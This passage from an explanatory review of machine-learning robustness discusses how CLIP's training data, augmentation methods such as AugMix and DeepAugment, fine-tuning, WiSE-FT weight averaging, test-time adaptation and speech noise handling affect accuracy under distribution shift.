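The LAION model and OpenAI's model are almost equal on ImageNet and ObjectNet, but the LAION model is seven points better on sketches and OpenAI's is ten points better on ImageNet-A. Both were trained with the same method on about the same number of pictures, so these differences most likely come from what the pictures showed.

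### Removing pictures that resemble the test

Web-scale data may help because varied pictures teach a network features that work on anything, or because the data contain pictures like those in the test. LAION-400M contains near-copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contains near-copies of 0.04%. CLIP correctly labelled 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in its training data, and 35% of those whose closest training picture was quite different. This suggests that close matches help but does not prove it, because common objects may be both easier to recognise and more often drawn.

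Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the lookalikes and trained CLIP again:

1. For each test picture, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, using the lists of numbers from an existing CLIP model.
2. Delete every web picture that is more similar to the test picture than that.
3. Train a new CLIP model on what remains.

After this, the web collection was no closer to any test picture than ImageNet itself.

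| Training pictures | Pictures removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pictures and ImageNet | – | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without lookalikes of ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without lookalikes of ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without lookalikes of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP still scored 44.8% when trained without images that closely resembled the test images, so removing them erased only about 15% of its advantage. The researchers concluded that this resemblance contributes to CLIP's advantage but is not the main cause.

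### Removing every drawing

A year later, several of the same researchers tried to remove a whole style of image from the training data (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). Deleting only the pictures most like a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of cats, chairs and buses, from which a network can still learn what sketches look like.

Researchers labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. A picture counted as natural if it kept the fine texture of real surfaces and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most drawings and paintings. They trained classifiers on these labels and set the confidence threshold so that 98% of the pictures accepted in a check were correctly classified. They then used the classifiers to select 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions. Renditions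 still made up at least 6.4% of the collection from the 2023 experiment, or more than 11 million pictures.

They then trained CLIP models on 57 million pictures each, with different mixtures:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural pictures | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% |
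| Random selection from LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

The first column of results gives average accuracy on five sets of photographs, including ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, and the second gives average accuracy on seven sets of renditions. Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by nearly 19 points, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. After the researchers removed some pictures of the wrong kind from the test sets, accuracy on renditions was 17.8% for the model trained on natural pictures and 39.6% for the one trained on the random selection.

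The strict filter also removed tens of millions of ambiguous pictures, such as collages, so the lack of renditions might not fully explain the lost accuracy. The results from the two mixtures remove most of this doubt, because adding renditions alone restored the accuracy. The filter also let some non-natural pictures through. If these made up 2% of the 57 million pictures, more than a million drawings or partial drawings could remain, and a model trained on none might do even worse.

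A fairly small share of renditions seems to be enough. The random selection contained an estimated 8% to 14% renditions, plus many ambiguous pictures, and did about as well on renditions as the mixtures with 23% and 28%. A developer who expects drawings may therefore gain more from adding some drawings to the training data than from adding many more photographs.

### Why the two removals gave different answers

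The 2023 experiment shows that CLIP can recognise a sketched dog without having trained on close matches to it, but the 2024 experiment shows that it does much worse if it has hardly seen sketches of anything. Both can be true if CLIP learns what a dog looks like from photographs and what sketching does to an object from sketches of other things, then combines the two. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023 but had not tested it.

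On that reading, CLIP generalises well to new combinations of familiar objects and styles, but poorly to new styles. Its score on ImageNet-Sketch mostly reflects how well it handles new combinations, although the test was meant to measure how well models handle new styles.

Training on photographs helps somewhat with drawings. When the researchers added renditions to sets of natural pictures, models that started with more natural pictures needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. But each rendition helped much more than each natural picture.

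Drawings in the training data did not noticeably help on new photographs. The model trained only on natural pictures had the same effective robustness on ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A as models trained on the full web mixture. Training images that resemble the test images don't explain the advantage on these sets either. In the 2023 experiment, LAION was not noticeably more similar to the three sets than ImageNet was, and removing the 266,025 closest matches to ObjectNet lowered accuracy on it only from 44.0% to 43.7%.

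This is the best evidence that varied training produces better generalisation, but the similarity measure comes from a CLIP model, which may rate two pictures of a chair as alike whether the chair is upright or upside down. Web photographs could therefore cover unusual angles much better than ImageNet does without the measure showing it. A test like the one on drawings would require removing all photographs of objects at odd angles, which is hard because they don't form a distinct group that a program can easily pick out.

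Results on unusual image distortions are mixed. Feuer and colleagues found that the large CLIP model kept 94% of its ImageNet accuracy under natural shifts but only 68% under artificial ones such as noise, blur and compression. No model in their survey kept 90% under artificial shifts. On LAION-C, whose distortions should be rare even on the web, the best recent large models far outscored ResNet-50. The presence of similar images in the training data cannot easily explain that gap on its own, but the large models also differ from ResNet-50 in size and training method.

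The removal experiments used small CLIP models, which in the later experiments were trained on at most 57 million pictures. The effect of removing renditions was stable between 4 million and 57 million pictures, which gives some reason to expect it in larger models. Applying the result to the vision-language models of 2026, which train on far more data and in several stages, is an extrapolation.

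### How much can more hours of speech explain?

*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* credits both the scale and the diversity of Whisper's data for its robustness. Radford and colleagues varied only the scale, by training medium-sized models on random parts of the collection. Average WER on 12 English datasets was:

| Hours of training data | Average English WER |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% |
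| 6,811 | 19.6% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% |

The model trained on 3,405 hours of speech did about as badly as wav2vec 2.0 did on a similar group of datasets, so variety is not enough when there is little data. Increasing the data twelvefold from about 54,000 hours lowered the word error rate by only one more point. Radford and colleagues suggest that the models were too small or had not trained long enough to use all the data, or that recognition was approaching the limit set by human performance.

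These results don't show whether size improves robustness or just accuracy in general. We would also need each model's LibriSpeech score to see whether errors fell faster on other datasets than on LibriSpeech. OpenAI has not released Whisper's training recordings, so outsiders can't run a speech version of the experiment on drawings, for instance by removing all speech with background noise or all speakers with a certain accent.

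Differences between languages give the clearest sign that coverage matters for speech. Radford and colleagues compared the hours of training data for each language with Whisper's WER on FLEURS, which has similar sentences in many languages. On logarithmic scales, the hours accounted for 83% of the variation in WER, and WER halved for every sixteenfold increase in data:

WER ∝ hours^(−1/4)

If WER halves with each 16-fold increase in training data, a language with a WER of 40% after 100 hours would need 1,600 hours to reach 20% and 25,600 to reach 10%. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean had higher error rates than this pattern predicts, perhaps because they have little in common with the European languages that dominate the data. The persistent accent gap within English may have a similar cause, but the number of training hours for each accent is not public.

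Even a count of the hours of training data can be misleading. Whisper's data appeared to include 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, yet the model translated Welsh unusually badly. Radford and colleagues found that most of these recordings were English speech with English captions, and that a program had misidentified the speech as Welsh.

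## Which training and adaptation methods reduce the loss?

Several methods recover part of the accuracy lost on unfamiliar inputs, but they usually help most when those inputs resemble the ones used in training. Training on distorted copies of pictures can remove about 30% of a classifier's error on corrupted pictures, but it hardly helps the classifier recognise shopfronts in another country. Averaging a web-trained model's weights from before and after further training usually improves accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. In speech recognition, removing background noise before transcription helps some older recognisers but makes the best recent ones less accurate.

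### Training on distorted copies of pictures

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the training pictures while keeping their labels. A network that sees only one kind of distortion tends to memorise it and gains little on others. Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, therefore combined many random alterations:

1. Make three altered copies of a picture, each with one to three random operations, such as rotating it, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels.
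2. Blend the three copies, using random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1.
3. Blend the result with the original picture, using another random weight m:

training picture = m × original + (1 − m) × (w₁ × copy 1 + w₂ × copy 2 + w₃ × copy 3)

Blending in the original keeps the object recognisable. The network trains on the original and two such blends, with a penalty if it gives the three versions different label probabilities:

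loss = error on the original + λ × disagreement between the three versions

λ sets the weight of the penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues left out of AugMix every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, including noise, blur, brightness and contrast. AugMix lowered ResNet-50's corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4% and its error on clean pictures from 23.9% to 22.4%. They trained the AugMix network for 180 passes through the data, twice the usual number, so longer training may explain some of the gain on clean pictures.

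Most of the benefit seems to come from varying the training images. On damaged versions of the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs, random alterations alone cut one network's error rate from 26.9% to 17.0%, and adding the blending and the penalty cut it to 11.2%.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced DeepAugment, which distorts training pictures using a network built to compress or sharpen pictures. It randomly alters the network, for example by setting some of its internal numbers to zero or reversing their sign, then passes each picture through it. The output still shows the object, but with odd colours and textures. DeepAugment lowered ResNet-50's corruption error from 76.7% to 60.4%, and combining it with AugMix lowered the error to 53.6%. The combination raised the error on clean pictures by only 0.3 points, to 24.2%.

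*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) suggests that augmentations work better when they produce many images close to the original. AugMix does this, and it was among the most robust methods on small images. Repainting photographs in the style of artworks produced no close copies and did not improve robustness. But closeness can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of repainting lowered ResNet-50's corruption error from 76.7% to 69.3% in *The Many Faces of Robustness*.

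### Do the gains carry over to real photographs?

Taori and colleagues argued in 2020 that training and adaptation methods mostly do not reduce the loss of accuracy. Among models trained for robustness or on extra data, effective robustness to artificial corruption correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. *The Many Faces of Robustness* disputed this conclusion using other kinds of image. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix reduced ResNet-50's error rate from 63.9% to 53.2% on ImageNet-R and from 58.7% to 51.7% on 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr.

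Both results can be right, because the two sides tested different shifts. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary, clear photographs, and most of the accuracy lost on it seems to come from objects that people also find harder to recognise, which augmentation can do little to fix. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 also varies so little between models that measurement error could hide a modest relationship. Renditions and blurry photographs differ from ImageNet in texture and fine detail, which these augmentations alter. Taori and colleagues themselves found that combining DeepAugment and AugMix gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R.

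Only part of the gain carries over, even from simulated blur to real blur. The combination lowered the error rate by 20 points on ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur and by 7 points on the real blurry photographs. The real gain was therefore about a third of the simulated one, close to the 0.42 points gained on blurred photographs taken by blind people for each point gained on simulated blur.

Augmentation helped even less when the country changed. *The Many Faces of Robustness* also tested networks that identify the type of business from street photographs of shopfronts. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on North American pictures had an error rate of 27.2% on new pictures from North America and 56.7% on pictures from France. AugMix lowered the French rate to 55.4%, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1% and raised the North American rate by 3.3 points. French shopfronts differ in architecture and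 design, and distorting the colours of North American pictures does not teach a network about those differences.

Two versions of ResNeXt-101, a larger network from the same paper, allow a comparison between augmentation and more data. One was trained with both augmentations, and the other was first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures.

| Test | Ordinary training | DeepAugment and AugMix | Instagram pictures first |
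|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, error rate | 20.7% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| ImageNet-C, corruption error | 66.7% | 44.5% | 51.7% |
| ImageNet-R, error rate | 57.5% | 47.9% | 24.2% |
| ImageNet-A, error rate | 89.8% | 88.5% | 54.6% |

Augmentation did better on artificially damaged images, while training on Instagram pictures did far better on renditions (ImageNet-R) and on images that ResNet-50 had misclassified. Instagram contains many drawings and other artworks, so ImageNet-R probably differed little from that network's training data.

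### Why fine-tuning can lower accuracy under shift

Developers usually build a large image classifier by fine-tuning a network that has already learned from web pictures, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. This raises accuracy on that task but can lower it on everything else.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared full fine-tuning with training only a new final layer. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning was more accurate in-distribution (85% against 83%) but less accurate under shift (59% against 66%).

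Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes how the network processes inputs like the training examples and leaves its processing of other inputs nearly as it was. The final layer adjusts to the changed part and no longer fits the rest. A small example, calculated from the equations in their proof, shows the effect. Suppose that each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The network computes:

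answer = v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Earlier training has set b₁ and b₂ to their ideal value, 1. The new final layer, v, starts at 0. x₂ is 0 in all the new training examples.

- Training only v brings it to 2. The network computes 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is correct for every input.
- Training all three numbers in tiny steps brings v to 1.25 and b₁ to 1.6, and leaves b₂ at 1. The network computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is correct for every training example and wrong whenever x₂ is not 0.

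The number b₂ never changes because it has no effect on the training error while x₂ is 0. To fix this, Kumar and colleagues propose training the final layer first and then the whole network. In the example, v would already be 2 when full training began, so nothing would need to change. On the ten datasets, this two-step method was on average 1 point more accurate in distribution than ordinary fine-tuning and 10 points more accurate under shift. Ordinary fine-tuning can still beat training only the final layer if the original network is poor or the shift is small.

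Fine-tuning can lower accuracy on shifted data even when the final layer fits well from the start. CLIP can build its initial final layer from captions such as "a photo of a fox". *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet from this starting point lowered its average accuracy on five shifted datasets from 73.4% to 68.6%.

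### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues recovered that loss, and more, by averaging two versions of the network. A network's weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages each weight before fine-tuning (θ₀) with the same weight after fine-tuning (θ₁):

new weight = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ₁

Setting α = 0 gives the original network, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The table shows top-1 accuracy for a large CLIP model, where the average uses α = 0.5.

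| Test set | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned on ImageNet | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |

Fine-tuning helped on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, and hurt on the other four shifted sets. The averaged network beat both of the networks it was made from on all six test sets. It takes no longer to run than a single network, because averaging produces one set of weights.

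Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks works because the fine-tuned network started from the original and has stayed close enough to it that the networks in between remain accurate, though nobody has fully explained why. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights normally gives a network no better than chance.

When fine-tuning changes only the final layer, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the two networks' scores for each label. Suppose the original network scores a sketch 5 for "fox" and 1 for "wolf", while the fine-tuned one scores it 2 and 3. The averages are 3.5 and 2, so the answer is "fox". Wortsman and colleagues found that the original network tended to have the larger gap between its top two scores on shifted pictures, and the fine-tuned network on ImageNet pictures. The network better suited to a picture therefore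 tends to determine the answer.

Averaging also makes the outcome less dependent on training settings. Models trained with two different learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the weights, differed in accuracy by at most 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift. A developer could not have known which rate to choose from ImageNet accuracy alone.

The benefit is smaller for smaller models. For a mid-sized CLIP, *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports an average accuracy across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R of 62.6% for the original model, 60.4% after fine-tuning and 66.6% with WiSE-FT. On ImageNet-R alone, WiSE-FT recovered most of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning but remained 2.5 points below the original's 77.6%.

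WiSE-FT also depends on having a good original model. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that WiSE-FT improved every fine-tuning method tested on a mixture of photographs, sketches and other styles, but made results worse on wildlife photographs, which CLIP recognises poorly without fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues found a gain of 6.2 points on wildlife photographs, also with a weak original model. The two papers used different fine-tuning methods, which may explain the conflict. Trying several values of α requires no further training, so a developer with some labelled pictures from the new cameras can easily check whether WiSE-FT helps.

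Other methods constrain the fine-tuning itself. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares several, including FLYP, which trains CLIP on the new labelled data using its original task of matching pictures to captions.

### Adapting while the system is in use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network using the unlabelled pictures it receives in use. The simplest version updates normalisation statistics. Many convolutional networks rescale their internal values using an average μ and a standard deviation σ stored during training:

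rescaled value = (value − μ) / σ

Fog or noise changes the typical size of these values, so the stored statistics no longer fit. Suppose a value averaged 4 in training with a standard deviation of 2, but averages 2 in fog with a standard deviation of 1. A value of 3 is high for a foggy picture. The stored statistics turn it into (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5, so the next layer receives a low value. Statistics from a batch of foggy pictures turn it into (3 − 2)/1 = 1, which is correctly high.

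This correction suits damage that affects every picture in a similar way. It should help less with unusual viewpoints or new designs of an object, which may not change the averages much. It also requires a varied batch. If a wildlife camera sends 50 pictures of deer, the new statistics partly reflect the deer, and rescaling removes some of the evidence that the pictures show deer. Many transformers, including standard versions of ViT, calculate their statistics separately for each picture, so they have no stored ones to replace.

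Another version makes the network more decisive. Entropy measures how widely a network spreads its probabilities over the labels:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Tent, a method from 2020, adjusts a small set of scaling numbers in the network to lower the entropy of its predictions on the incoming pictures. Entropy is lower when the network gives most of the probability to one answer. For example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% have an entropy of 0.90, while 90%, 8% and 2% have an entropy of 0.38. The idea is that a network's predictions usually have lower entropy when they are right, so lowering the entropy should make more of them right.

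However, low entropy does not guarantee a correct answer. A network that labels every picture "fox" with 100% confidence has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible. Each confident mistake pushes the network towards repeating it. Over thousands of updates, accuracy can therefore collapse below that of the unadapted network, especially when the weather or lighting keeps changing. Developers can limit this risk by skipping pictures on which the network is very unsure, pulling the weights back towards their original values, or periodically restarting from the original network.

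A short test cannot show whether a model's accuracy will slowly collapse as it keeps adapting. Studies that use only severity 5, the highest level in ImageNet-C, also don't show whether adaptation is worth the risk on mildly corrupted images, where there is little accuracy to recover.

### Adding noise, echo and gaps to speech

Speech developers can create noisy training data from clean recordings without transcribing anything again. They add a recorded noise, multiplied by a factor g that gives the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) they want:

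g = √[speech power / (noise power × 10^(SNR/10))]

If the speech has four times the power of the noise and the target is 10 dB, g is √(4/10), or about 0.63. To add echo, they use a room's impulse response, a recording of how a single sharp click dies away there. They replace each sound reading in the speech with a copy of that response, scaled to the reading, and add up the copies. The result sounds as if the speech were spoken in that room.

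SpecAugment, which Google researchers introduced in 2019, blanks out random frequency bands and time intervals in the table of sound that a recogniser receives. It can also slightly stretch or squeeze the recording in time. The recogniser has to identify "seven", for example, with its high frequencies or its middle missing. This resembles noise that hides part of a word, but it does not imitate a competing voice. OpenAI used SpecAugment for Whisper large-v2 but also trained that model for longer than its predecessor, so comparing the two models cannot isolate SpecAugment's effect.

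In the Dutch experiment by Patel, Hutiri and colleagues, training on altered copies of recordings improved recognition for adult native speakers but not for non-native adults. Altering a native speaker's recordings evidently did not supply the pronunciations that the recogniser lacked.

### Fine-tuning on accented speech

Haq and colleagues fine-tuned two speech recognisers on a bank's recordings of financial questions in various British accents, with noise and telephone-like sound quality. On their CavaBench test, the word error rate (WER) of Nemotron, a recogniser for live transcription, fell from 18.2% to 16.1%, and it fell by 1.5 to 3.0 points for each of the four groups of speakers. Parakeet's WER fell only from 16.6% to 16.5%. Its WER fell from 18.2% to 17.1% for the mixed group of other British accents but rose from 16.2% to 16.6% for non-British speakers.

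Haq and colleagues conclude that the gap in robustness comes from training data rather than model design. Parakeet's result makes that doubtful, because the same recordings hardly helped it. However, it was fine-tuned through a small add-on, which may have limited how much it could learn. The training recordings also covered the same subject as the test and included telephone audio, on which the fine-tuned models narrowed the gap to their rivals. Nemotron may therefore have learned about bank questions and telephone lines as much as about accents.

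Further training can also make a recogniser less accurate on speech unlike the new data, which is called forgetting. Whisper's large model did slightly worse on spontaneous discussions after Jin and colleagues trained it further on GLOBE's short accented clips. CavaBench contains only financial questions, so it cannot show whether Nemotron lost accuracy on ordinary conversation. Mixing some of the original training data into the new data is a common precaution. Averaging the model's weights from before and after further training might also help, but Wortsman and colleagues tested that only on image classifiers.

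### Cleaning the sound first can hurt

In 2026, de Oliveira and colleagues tested whether removing noise before transcription reduces the loss. They used five noise-removal programs and the same recordings as in their listening experiment.

| Listener or recogniser | Word accuracy, noisy | After the worst program | After the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 95.0% | 73.4% | 89.8% |
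| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 94.1% | 77.9% | 91.4% |
| People | 85.6% | 69.0% | 81.2% |
| Whisper Base | 85.4% | 64.4% | 83.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 70.2% | 68.5% | 81.1% |
| QuartzNet | 58.2% | 59.7% | 72.7% |

Every program for cleaning up noisy speech lowered the accuracy of Parakeet, Whisper and people but raised QuartzNet's. According to de Oliveira and colleagues, the large recognisers probably did worse because their training data included noisy speech but not speech that such programs had processed. The programs leave traces, such as smeared or altered consonants, so cleaning replaces noise that Parakeet is used to with distortions that it isn't. QuartzNet handles noise so badly that even imperfect cleaning helps.

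Human listeners' results suggest that noise-removal programs also damage the words. If a program removes a faint "f" along with the hiss, neither a listener nor a recogniser can detect it. Programs that generate new sound can even replace it with a different consonant.

Sound quality is a poor guide to how easily speech can be transcribed. The program with the highest automatic rating for sound quality (3.46 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.91 for the noisy originals) was the worst program for transcription for every listener and recogniser in the table.

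These results come from only 30 recordings, and the programs were all trained on one dataset and separately from any recogniser. Joint training might avoid some of the damage. Earlier work that de Oliveira and colleagues cite improved recognition by mixing some of the noisy recording back into the cleaned one, which can restore speech that the program had removed.

### Gains on the shift trained for and on others

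*The Many Faces of Robustness* allows a direct comparison because it includes a network trained with only one kind of noise, speckle noise, which makes each pixel randomly brighter or darker. Speckle noise resembles three of ImageNet-C's 15 main corruptions but is not one of them. The table shows corruption errors for ResNet-50.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Speckle noise | DeepAugment and AugMix |
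|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 82% | 47% | 45% |
| Gaussian noise | 80% | 51% | 46% |
| Pixelation | 77% | 72% | 43% |
| Motion blur | 78% | 77% | 50% |
| Contrast | 71% | 70% | 48% |
| Fog | 66% | 66% | 54% |

Training on speckle noise brought large gains on similar noise but almost none on blur, contrast or fog. The varied distortions did slightly better even on noise, and far better on the other corruptions. Some of these distortions may resemble the test corruptions more than their makers intended. DeepAugment lowered the corruption error on pixelation from 77% to 46% with only the sharpening network, and to 63% with only the compression network. A damaged sharpening network probably produces blocky pictures, which would resemble pixelated ones.

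Fine-tuning can raise a model's accuracy on the data it is tuned for while lowering it on shifted data. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised its accuracy there by 9.6 points but lowered its average accuracy on the five shifted sets by 4.8 points. With averaged weights, it gained 10.2 points on ImageNet and an average of 3.5 on the shifted sets. Even in this case, the best result here, the gain on ImageNet was about three times the gain on the shifted sets.
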